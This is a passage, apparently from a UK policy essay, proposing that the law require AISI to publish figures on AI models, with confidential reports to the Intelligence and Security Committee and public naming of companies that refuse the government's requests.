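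For models still within that period, the law could require a confidential report to a committee with security clearance, such as the Intelligence and Security Committee. A minister would have to give that committee a reason for keeping a name off the public list any longer.

Companies would object most to the list of refusals, particularly if it named them. But if the request had legal force, refusing it would break the law, and British regulators routinely name companies that do so. The government could introduce most of this duty now, without a bill, by instructing AISI to publish the figures. Legislation would mainly stop a later minister from ending the practice when the figures were embarrassing.
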